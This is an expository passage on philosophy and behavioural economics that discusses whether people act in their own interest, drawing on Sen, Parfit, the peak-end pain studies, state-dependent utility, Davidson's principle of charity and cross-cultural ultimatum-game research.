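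That definition misses some cases that seem to be commitment. Suppose a woman reports her employer for dumping waste, expecting to lose her job, but would have done the same if she had expected a reward. Her motive would presumably be the same either way. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for choosing, rather than in the welfare she expects. This makes commitment harder to observe, since the same act can come from either motive. Psychologists have designed experiments to separate the two motives, and these are part of the evidence on psychological egoism.

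In later work Sen broke the economists' picture of a self-interested person into three assumptions. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets them out:

- Self-centred welfare: her welfare depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she bases her choices entirely on pursuing her own goals.

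Someone who feels others' pain as her own violates the assumption of self-centred welfare, but she can still satisfy the other two. Osmani credits the economist Gary Becker with bringing this kind of altruism into economics. Becker's altruist cares about her children because their welfare raises hers, so her goal is still to maximise her own welfare. Commitment can lead a person to pursue goals other than her own welfare, or to make choices that aren't guided by her own goals.

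Sen argued in *Rational Fools* that economists wrongly expect one ranking of a person's options to represent her welfare, her values and her choices. Suppose a woman has £1,000 and can spend it on a holiday, give it to her sister, or give it to famine relief. The holiday would do her the most good and famine relief the least, but she thinks famine relief is morally best and the holiday worst. She gives the money to her sister. Her welfare and her values need separate rankings, and we couldn't have predicted her choice from either. Sen suggested that people also rank their own rankings. The woman may wish she were someone who put famine relief first, as a smoker may wish he didn't want to smoke.

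The philosopher Daniel Hausman would keep a single ranking for choice. He takes a preference to be a person's overall comparison of two options, after she has weighed her welfare, her principles and anything else she thinks relevant. Her ranking would then put her sister first, and her commitments would be among the reasons for it. This is simpler than Sen's scheme, but we still can't infer her welfare from her preference, because it already includes her principles.

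Philip Pettit objected in 2005 to Sen's more radical claim, that people sometimes act on goals other than their own. Pettit could see how a person might change her goals out of regard for others, but not how she could act intentionally while setting her own goals aside, because whatever she is trying to do is thereby a goal of hers. Sen replied with the example of an airline passenger who is enjoying the sun through his window. His neighbour, who wants to play a computer game, asks him to pull down the shade because the light makes the screen hard to see. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time, but he pulls down the shade. In Sen's view, the passenger is letting his neighbour pursue a goal that the passenger does not share, and we needn't invent a further goal of his own to explain it. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, also reports that Sen rejects the idea that some goal of the agent's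 must underlie all her choices.

Part of this dispute is about the word "goal". If a goal is whatever explains an intentional act, Pettit is right by definition. If it is a result that someone is trying to bring about, Sen has a point. A passenger whose goal was to help people play computer games would have offered before anyone asked, whereas one who only follows a rule of giving way to reasonable requests would not. Pettit's objection doesn't help an egoist under either definition, because a person's own goal can be something other than their own welfare.

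### A whole life or the present moment

What a person wants now may also conflict with what she will want later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit contrasted two theories of what people have most reason to do. On the self-interest theory, each person should try to make her own life go as well as possible for her, giving equal weight to every part of it. On the present-aim theory, she should do what would best fulfil the desires she has now, or those she would have now if she knew the facts and thought clearly.

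A woman of 25 may understand pensions well but not care what happens to her at 70. The self-interest theory implies that she is irrational not to save. The simplest version of the present-aim theory implies that she has no reason to save, because saving would fulfil none of her present desires.

Parfit argued that a present-aim theorist can turn the self-interest theorist's reply to the moralist against her. When the moralist asks her to give weight to other people's interests, she can ask why she should, since those people are not her. A present-aim theorist can likewise ask why she should give weight to what she will want in forty years, since she does not want it now. If it matters whose desire it is, perhaps it also matters when she has it. The natural reply is that the woman of 70 will be the same person and will feel the poverty herself. This reply has some force, though Parfit thought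 that being the same person over time matters less than we suppose.

The present-aim theory also has odd consequences if it accepts every desire. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit preferred a version of the theory on which some desires, such as this man's, are irrational even if they survive careful thought.

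These theories about reasons help explain why premise 3 of Overvold's argument was tempting. The soldier plausibly had most reason to do what he most wanted to do, knowing the facts, but it doesn't follow that doing it was good for him.

### Pain felt and pain remembered

In the cases so far, the choosers had other people or their own future desires to think about. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, found a gap between choice and benefit where only the chooser's own pain seemed to be at stake. In one trial, 32 male students each held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant but, for most of the students, less so. The order of the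 trials and the hand used for each varied. The students then chose which trial to repeat, though nobody had to repeat either.

Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial. They had all rated their discomfort throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average rating was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. Discomfort then fell by about 2.7 points during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly between the two.

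The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus an extra half-minute. If discomfort fell steadily from 8.3 to 5.6 during that half-minute, it added about 30 × 7 = 210 point-seconds, where one point-second is one point on the discomfort scale for one second. But Kahneman and colleagues had found in earlier studies that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. If the worst moment was about 8.4 in both trials, the average of worst and final discomfort is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7 for the long one. The long trial therefore leaves a better memory despite causing more total pain.

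Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish two meanings of "utility" in *Back to Bentham?*. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decision, and we can infer it from choices. Experienced utility, Bentham's sense of the word, is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is, and people can report it from moment to moment. For most of the students in this experiment, the long trial had higher decision utility but lower experienced utility.

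If the students valued an experience that improved towards the end, or wanted a nicer memory, the long trial may have been better for them on the desire theory, though not for a hedonist who counts only the pain in the water. Kahneman and colleagues still call the choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. They did not test this, but they seem very likely to be right.

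They are less sure what to conclude about medicine. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory. But patients who had been through both versions of a procedure might well choose to repeat the longer one. A desire theorist who relies on informed preferences has to decide whether people are better informed by a description of the procedure or by going through it, and here the two probably lead to opposite choices.

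The evidence that endings shape memory is stronger than the evidence that people choose more pain. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 estimates from earlier studies. Peaks and endings correlated at 0.58 with people's overall ratings of an experience, while its duration had almost no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted the ratings about as well, and the analysis did not cover choices. The pattern also seems weaker outside the laboratory. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research on ordinary days in three national samples, in which people rated a day largely by its average and gave little weight to its end.

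The evidence on cold-water choices comes mainly from the original team. When they ran the experiment again without asking for reports during the trials, 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial. Charles Schreiber and Kahneman later found similar choices with unpleasant sounds.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea in a larger trial of 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half of them, doctors left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as somewhat less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 on a ten-point scale against 4.9 for the others. Over about five years, 53 per cent of them came back for another colonoscopy, against 48 per cent of the others.

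A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what it found. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, calls the return rates significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment. The modified procedure lasted only about a minute longer on average, and average pain during it was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7), so total pain was about the same in both groups. The trial therefore doesn't show that patients preferred more pain.

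A repeat colonoscopy can also benefit a patient even if it hurts, because it can catch cancer early. The students who held their hands in cold water got no such benefit. If benefit means less pain, the 22 who chose the longer trial made a choice that was worse for them. But they may still have been trying to reduce their pain, since most of the students said afterwards that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall.

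## Benefit in fact and benefit as the person believes it

If the students who chose the longer cold-water trial did so to spare themselves pain, they were trying to benefit themselves and, by a hedonist's measure, failed. Saying that someone acted in her own interest may therefore mean that the act in fact benefited her, that it would have benefited her if her beliefs had been true, or, as some people use the phrase, only that she chose it.

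If someone chooses an option, it follows that she took it on purpose, but not that it benefits her or that she thinks it does. People sometimes do what they believe is bad for them, as weak-willed smokers do. So the claim that people act in their own interest isn't true by definition. Believing that something is in your interest doesn't make it so either. But beliefs matter to the claim that people *pursue* their interest, because a person has only her own beliefs to go by when she decides what to do.

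### The despot and the gin drinker

Socrates argues for a version of this distinction in Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation). Polus, a pupil of the orator Gorgias, says that orators and despots have great power because they can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates answers that they have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do whatever they think best but practically nothing that they wish to do.

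Plato has Socrates start from ordinary cases, and Polus accepts each step. A patient who takes unpleasant medicine wishes for health, not the medicine, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wishes for wealth, not the danger. In general, Socrates says, someone who does one thing for the sake of another wishes only for the other. People kill and banish because they think it better for themselves, so they wish for the benefit. If a despot has a man killed because he thinks he himself will be better off, when he will really be worse off, he has done what he thinks fit but not what he wishes. Polus had agreed that power is good for whoever has it, so this can't be great power.

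The weak step in Socrates' argument is the claim that people don't wish for the means. The patient surely does want to take the medicine, because he thinks it will make him well, just as the despot wants his enemy dead because he thinks he will benefit. If the killing harms him instead, he still gets the death he wanted, but not the benefit he wanted it for. This makes Socrates' conclusion less shocking than it sounded to Polus, but it is enough to support his point about power. Polus also concedes too quickly that people kill only because they think it better for themselves. A despot might kill for revenge, knowing that it will bring him down.

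The despot could know every fact about the killing and still be wrong about whether it is good for him. Socrates goes on to argue that committing an injustice is worse for a person than suffering one. Polus doesn't believe this, and in Plato's dialogue he immediately asks whether Socrates wouldn't envy a man who could kill as he saw fit.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gives an example of a simpler mistake in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic, and he believes that the stuff in front of him is gin when it is petrol. It seems natural to say that he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. But if he drinks it, we can explain why just as we would if it were gin, by saying that he wanted gin and thought this was gin. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink, but that he would be, "relative to his false belief, acting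 rationally".

So to predict whether the man will drink, we need to know what he thinks is in the bottle, and to decide whether to stop him, we need to know what is really in it. A theory that people pursue their own benefit predicts what they will do, so it has to be about benefit as they see it. It also supports the claim that people *get* what is good for them, but only when their beliefs are accurate enough. This condition matters for arguments that we should leave people alone because they look after their own interests.

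For Brandt, a person's interest is whatever he would want with full information. This may not work for someone Williams describes, who needs medicine but doesn't care about his health. His indifference doesn't rest on any false belief, and no amount of clear thinking would change it. Williams says that in one sense he has no reason to take the medicine. If an objective list of what is good for people includes health, the medicine would still be good for him.

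Most people are less certain than the gin drinker, so we have to work out expected utilities for them, as for the walker with the umbrella. Suppose a gin and tonic would be worth 10 to him, going without would be worth 0, and swallowing petrol would be worth −1,000, where the numbers measure how good each outcome is for him. If he is 99 per cent sure that the bottle holds gin, the expected utility of drinking is

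0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1,

so he should leave it alone, or at least sniff it first if that costs him little. If he is 99.9 per cent sure, the expected utility is 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, and he should drink. Now suppose we see him push the glass away. He may have doubts about the bottle, or he may be quite sure that it is gin and just not want any. We can't tell which from what he did.

### Why bets do not reveal beliefs

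Economists usually try to learn what people believe from how they bet. Someone who would rather stake her money on one horse than another presumably thinks the first more likely to win. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains that this method appeals partly because bets are meant to pick out the beliefs a person is prepared to act on. But the method works only if money is worth as much to her whichever horse wins.

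Baccelli's main example is a Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. We want to know how likely he thinks she is to live, so we offer him bets that pay £x if she lives and £y if she dies, where a negative number is a loss. Suppose that he gives her a probability of 1/2, and that money is worth twice as much to him if she lives, because they could enjoy it together. Then the expected utility of a bet is

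1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × y = x + y/2.

Suppose instead that he gives her a probability of 2/3 and money is worth the same to him either way. Then the expected utility is

2/3 × x + 1/3 × y = 2/3 × (x + y/2).

This is always two thirds of the earlier figure, so the two descriptions of Mr Smith rank every bet in the same order. On either description, for example, he is indifferent to a bet that wins him £10 if she lives and loses him £20 if she dies. We therefore could not learn from any bet which description is true. His choices depend only on the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of money if it happens, so we can raise one and lower the other without changing what he chooses.

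Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the utility of the money depends on the state of the world in which he receives it. Leonard Savage, a statistician, proved in 1954 that if a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, they fit exactly one set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. The game theorist Robert Aumann put this problem to Savage, using the example of the sick wife, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Savage agreed that it was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, *Belief identification by proxy*, 2025).

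Some forms of state-dependence do show up in choices. In another of Baccelli's cases, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that £x would be worth only √x to him, against x if she lived. He thinks she has a 1/2 chance of dying. We offer him either £100 if she dies, or £100 if she lives *and* a one-in-five draw comes up (a probability of 1/10, he thinks). The bet on the draw is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he chooses the draw and seems to think that she is very unlikely to die. With £9 at stake, the figures are 0.9 and 1.5, and he bets on her death. An observer who sees both choices will realise that something is wrong with the method. If money is simply worth twice as much to him when she lives, his choices won't reveal the problem.

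Both descriptions predict the same bets, but the difference between them matters when we want to know what someone believes. Baccelli imagines someone who asks a local expert which candidate will win a foreign election. The expert believes that one candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she received afterwards. She therefore won't bet on him, and anyone who copies her bets will back the wrong candidate. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some early theorists thought the difference didn't matter because the predicted bets are the same. Their view is reasonable if we only want to predict bets.

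Whether someone is acting in her own interest also depends on how much money is worth to her in different circumstances. In Tsakas's version of the story, the husband is paralysed and may recover. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, so she would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering, because 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, she must think he has a 10 per cent chance.

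Suppose the true chance of recovery is 10 per cent. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, the insurance has an expected gain of $80,000, and she is indifferent only because she is far too hopeful. A doctor could help her greatly by correcting her. If money is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, she has made no mistake, and a doctor who talked her into buying the insurance would not be helping her. A factor of 81 is extreme, but a smaller one would raise the same difficulty. We can't say whether her choice served her interest without knowing what she believed, and we can't infer that from the choice alone.

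### The same conduct with opposite aims

Mr Smith maximises his expected utility without error, but real people also forget things and plan badly, which makes their aims even harder to infer. A chess player who loses every game may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result of this kind, as part of research on how a computer might learn people's aims by watching them.

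They write π for everything a person would do in every situation. R stands for her aims, expressed as a number for each act in each situation, and p for her way of turning aims into acts, including all of her biases. An account of her fits if p(R) = π. Suppose an observer already knows π perfectly, so that watching her for longer would teach him nothing. He still has to split π into p and R, and at least three odd accounts fit:

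- **A perfect maximiser.** R gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and p picks the act with the highest number.
- **A perfect minimiser with the opposite aims.** R gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and p picks the act with the lowest number.
- **Someone with no aims.** R gives 0 to everything, and p produces π regardless.

All three accounts fit LM's refusal of blood. On the first, she is a perfect maximiser who wanted to refuse and did. On the second, she is a minimiser who wanted not to refuse but always acts against her wishes. On the third, she has no aims and simply refuses. Any other set of aims fits too, because we can always suppose a p that produces π whatever the aims are. The first account is Sen's "definitional egoism" in symbols, since it says that she values doing exactly what she does.

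When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. If K is that length and c is a small number of extra instructions, their argument runs:

1. A program that prints any fitting pair can be extended to print π, because it only has to apply p to R. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.
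2. A program that prints π needs only a few more instructions to print any of the odd pairs. So K(odd pair) ≤ K(π) + c.
3. So K(odd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c. No fitting account, however sensible, is more than slightly simpler than the odd ones.

A sensible account also has a twin with the opposite aims. Let −p be the way of deciding that treats any set of aims as p would treat their opposites. Then −p applied to −R gives the same acts as p applied to R. The twin adds only a couple of minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The extra signs are not a good reason to prefer the original under Occam's razor, because program lengths depend on the programming language, and a difference that small could go the other way in another language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the choice of language matters for the whole argument. Because somebody could design a language in which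 the code for the sensible account is a single character, they assume one without such tricks.

They also conjecture that the odd accounts are probably simpler than the sensible one, because a sensible account has to state how strong each bias is. For instance, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

But describing the aims and habits that produce a person's behavior may well be the shortest way to describe everything the person would do. If so, the sensible account would be about as simple as any other.

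Another reply is that we can build odd theories in physics the same way, yet physicists don't conclude that they can't discover the laws of nature. One such theory holds that the universe began empty and that a single law lists everything that has happened since. This is a fair point against relying on the three odd accounts, but it is less effective against the twin with the opposite aims, which has just as much structure as the sensible account. The choice between the sensible account and this twin matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the person, because a benefit on one account is a harm on the other.

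People can read each other's aims, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

### Asking people what they expect

The obvious way to find out what Mr Smith believes is to ask him. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should do this much more often. The same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so he recommended asking people what percentage chance they give to events that matter to them, and combining the answers with their choices. Tsakas mentions a study of contraception by Adeline Delavande that does this. If we know how likely a woman thinks she is to become pregnant with each method, we can infer something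 from her choice about how much she minds the possible outcomes.

The usual objection to asking people what they believe is that they lose nothing by answering inaccurately. Mr Smith may say that his wife will live because he can't bear to say anything else, or because she is in the room. He may also never have thought about her chances as a percentage. Economists often respond by paying people for accurate answers, but inferring a belief from a paid answer again assumes that the person acts in their own interest.

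Suppose Mr Smith reports a probability r that his wife will live. We pay him £100 minus a penalty of £100 × (1 − r)² if she lives or £100 × r² if she dies. If he thinks the probability is 1/2 and money is worth the same to him either way, he does best by reporting 1/2. Now suppose money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. An honest report earns him £75 whether she lives or dies, with an expected utility of 1/2 × 2 × 75 + 1/2 × 75 = 112.5. If he reports 2/3, he gets about £88.89 if she lives and £55.56 if she dies, and his expected utility rises to its maximum of about 116.7. He therefore reports 2/3, the same wrong answer we would have inferred from his bets.

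Tsakas proposes a way round this. We ask the paralysed man's wife about something related to his recovery, rather than the recovery itself, that she doesn't care about for its own sake. He calls this a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a trial of a new drug, and she knows that he had an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. We ask her how likely it is that he got the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he stays paralysed.

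We pay her for an accurate answer to the question about recovery only if he recovers. However much money is worth to her in that case, it is worth the same whether he took the drug or the placebo, so she has no incentive to shade her answer. The same goes for the question about paralysis. Suppose she answers 80 per cent and 40 per cent. If q is the probability she gives to his recovering in the trial, her answers have to average out to the 50 per cent that she was told:

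0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 0.25.

She therefore puts the probability that he gets the placebo and recovers at 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The probability that he gets the placebo is 0.5, so her probability that he recovers if he gets it is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10 per cent. A placebo should make no difference to his chances, so this is also the chance of recovery she gave him before anyone mentioned the trial.

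The calculation is sound, but it relies on assumptions that her choices can't confirm. Once she knows how he is, she must not care which treatment he had, which would be false if the drug had nasty side effects. She must also believe the 50 per cent figure and think that the placebo does nothing. Tsakas accepts that he has replaced one untestable assumption with others, but argues that we can look for a proxy that makes them plausible. If no trial is running, we could tell her that a doctor has predicted recovery, but has a 50 per cent chance of being a charlatan. This fits fairly well with Baccelli's claim that any complete solution has to use more than choices.

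In practice, people also find such questions hard, and small errors in their answers can change the result a lot. If the wife had said 45 per cent instead of 40, the same calculation would put her belief in his recovery at about 6 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent if she had said 35.

### Davidson's principle of charity

Asking people what they believe also assumes that we understand their answers. Speech is conduct, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. Someone who had the opposite aims to LM's, and who always acted to fulfil them as little as possible, would give the same answers in the same tone of voice.

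The philosopher Donald Davidson approached this problem by imagining a speaker whose language we don't know. Suppose he says a certain sentence whenever it starts to rain. We could guess what the sentence means if we knew that he believed it was raining and was saying what he believed, and we could work out what he believes if we knew what the sentence means, but at the start we know neither. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which is to assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things and that his beliefs mostly fit together, and to work out what he means on that basis. He thought we need similar assumptions to work out what people want.

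Davidson's principle of charity counts strongly against reading LM as a perfect minimiser. On that reading, she wanted to accept blood, knew exactly how to accept it, and told two doctors that she refused. We could use her supposed wants to make sense of what she says and does only by reversing all of it, so we would have no grounds for calling them her wants.

He drew the stronger conclusion that nothing can have beliefs and desires without some coherence among them. He compared this to measuring length. We can assign lengths to rods only if, whenever A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is also longer than C. If our measurements broke this rule, we would suspect the ruler or doubt that we were measuring length. Similarly, if a creature's movements fitted no largely coherent set of beliefs and desires, we would have no reason to think that it had any, and so no reason to call it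 a very irrational agent.

If Davidson is right, an observer has to assume that people are largely coherent before he can describe them as choosing anything, so their general coherence is not an empirical discovery. Observers can still discover particular lapses. We can recognise the stamp collector's swaps as inconsistent because so much else about her makes sense. She can tell the stamps apart, and she knows what ten cents and a swap are.

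One objection is that charity can lead us to the wrong interpretation. If we try to make as many of the gin drinker's beliefs true as we can, we should say that he knows the bottle holds petrol and wants to drink petrol. It is much more sensible to say he has made a mistake, especially if the bottle has a gin label on it. The philosopher Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that we should attribute the beliefs and desires that would make the person's thinking most like our own, which allows for mistakes we might have made in their place. But interpreters then have to decide which mistakes are understandable, and people disagree about that, partly because of culture, and even about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a standard puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after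 hearing an argument for the other side.

Another objection is that Davidson confuses what we need to interpret people with what is going on in their heads. Perhaps we can't make sense of anyone without assuming that she is coherent, but she might be less coherent than we assume. This objection is natural given *realism* about beliefs, the view that they are real states of mind which our descriptions can get wrong. *Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that descriptions with different beliefs and utilities can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If so, there is a fact about whether Mr Smith gives his wife a probability of 1/2 or 2/3, even if no bet could reveal it. Davidson would probably have replied that there is nothing more to a person's beliefs than what an interpreter with all the evidence could find out. That claim is much harder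 to accept than the advice to interpret people charitably, which doesn't depend on it.

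## How world views shape benefit, and how interest shapes belief

The gin drinker was mistaken only about how to get what he wanted. A world view, which is a person's connected beliefs about how the world works and what matters in it, can also affect that person's goals. If LM wanted to obey God for its own sake, and not just to live for ever, her faith gave her a goal that her doctors may not have shared.

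If world views set ends in this way, people who agree about all the facts and have the same options can still want different things and, on a desire theory of welfare, benefit from different things. One way to find out how much their ends differ is to offer them all the same thing, such as money.

### Bargaining in 15 societies

Economists often use the ultimatum game to study self-interest. An experimenter gives a sum of money to one player, the proposer, who offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players want only money, the responder will accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. University students rarely offer so little. Their average offer is usually 40 to 45 per cent, their most common offer is half, and they turn down offers of 20 per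 cent about half the time.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, asked whether this is true of people in general or only of students. Field researchers ran the game with 564 pairs in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Each pair played once, without learning who the other player was, for at least a day's local wages. The results varied much more than they do among students, as these seven groups show:

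| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The highest average offer, 57 per cent, came from the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who played for cigarettes because cash would have looked like gambling. At the other extreme, over three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30 per cent, and responders refused only one. The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones. Someone who only wanted more money would have accepted both. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt, so the Au and Gnau may well have seen a generous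 offer as a burden.

Two rankings of the societies predicted their average offers. One ranked them by how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating with others outside the immediate family. The other combined involvement in markets, settlement size and political complexity. Together the rankings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies. Sex, age, schooling and relative wealth barely predicted offers once the researchers allowed for differences between groups.

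This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers made several of the underlying rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until nobody wanted to move. They also can't tell whether markets make people more generous or generous people take to markets more easily. A proposer's society accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers. The rest was between people in the same society, so a world view shared by a whole society can't explain it.

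Differences in method are a smaller worry. The researcher who worked with the Aché compared the game to the way they share the fat of a hunted animal, which may have encouraged fair offers. But John Patton used the same procedure with both the Quichua and the Achuar of Ecuador, and their average offers still differed, at 25 and 43 per cent. In a second round of games, published in *Science* in 2010, the team measured market involvement by the share of food a household bought, and again found higher offers where that share was higher. Followers of Christianity or Islam also tended to offer more.

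A proposer who wants only money may still offer a lot for fear of refusal, so Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would have earned proposers the most, given how often responders in their society refused. Average offers were above this figure in every society where the researchers could calculate it, though in about half the gap might be due to chance. Ordinary caution about risk is not a plausible explanation for the higher offers. For it to explain those of the Shona in Zimbabwe, a proposer would have had to value an even chance of keeping $9 at only four cents.

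But proposers who greatly overestimated the risk of refusal could have made the same offers purely to earn money. As with Mr Smith's bets, the same choice fits more than one combination of aims and beliefs. In three of the societies, people also gave strangers 20 to 32 per cent on average when the strangers could not refuse, which is harder to explain by fear of refusal.

Low offers are also ambiguous. A member of the team later argued on Evonomics, an economics website, that people in small-scale societies who keep the money are favouring their family and local network over strangers. If so, the Machiguenga proposers may have been no more selfish than the students.

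### Sacred values

The Au and Gnau refused money when it came in a form they may have disliked. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether offering money can make people more hostile to a compromise. It surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

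All the participants opposed giving up what was in dispute, which was land for the settlers and the right to return to their former homes in Israel for the refugees. Ginges and colleagues call those who said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving it up "moral absolutists". Moral absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees.

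Each participant responded to one of three types of hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. In one of the settler experiments, the deals were:

- **Basic deal.** Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
- **Deal with money.** The terms are the same, and the United States also pays Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession.** The terms are the same, and the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

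Adding a material benefit to the deal reduced anger at it and support for violent opposition to it among participants who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. For example, the odds that an absolutist refugee reported joy at hearing of a suicide attack fell by about half when the deal included one. These concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work, so absolutists were probably not just responding to better prospects of peace.

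The reaction to money need not be incoherent, though Ginges and colleagues call it irrational. A person can consistently rank a deal with a payment below the same deal without one, just as someone who would help a friend move house may be offended by an offer of cash. The result refutes the assumption that adding money always makes an option better, and a theory of self-interest that measures benefit in money relies on that assumption. It doesn't show that the absolutists acted against what they saw as their own good. In a later review, Ginges and Atran argue that cost-benefit self-interest doesn't adequately explain political violence and self-sacrifice, because people may follow principles even when the prospects are poor. That seems right for the kinds of costs and benefits in these deals, but someone who expects a reward in heaven may be acting on principle and also expecting to benefit.

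The deals were also imaginary, so a participant could reject a billion dollars a year without losing any money. Earlier laboratory work, mostly with North American students, had led some psychologists to call such values "pseudosacred", because people found ways to compromise once the price was high enough. Ginges and colleagues partly answered this objection by studying people who were living through a real dispute, but they still offered no real money. They assigned the deals at random but could not assign absolutism, so the absolutists may have differed from their neighbours in other ways that explain their anger.

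In a summary for the Library of Social Science (2018), Atran reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. These results come from his own work with Ginges and Douglas Medin, so they extend the finding to more places but do not independently replicate it.

### Are tastes the same everywhere?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". On their account, when people behave differently, as whale hunters, Amazonian gardeners and settlers do, an economist should look for a difference in what they know, what they can do or what things cost them, rather than in what they want.

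Stigler and Becker base their argument on a distinction between what people buy and what they want it for. A household combines the goods it buys with time and skill to produce the things it cares about. Consider two sisters who value musical enjoyment equally. One has years of training and gets as much enjoyment from one hour of listening as the other gets from three, so the untrained sister will seek less of it. If she starts listening more, she will gain skill and need less time for the same enjoyment. She may seem to be acquiring a taste for music when her tastes have not changed. Stigler and Becker explain fashion in a similar way. Everyone wants social distinction, and new clothes are one way to get it, but they stop working once everyone else has bought them too.

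We can describe the bargaining results by supposing that everyone wants to eat and to have a good name. A Lamalera hunter depends on a large crew, so a reputation for meanness could harm him badly. A Machiguenga family mostly feeds itself and has less to lose. Their offers then differ because meanness would hurt the hunter more. Similarly, a settler willing to accept money for land might lose his friends, or believe that he would lose God's favour.

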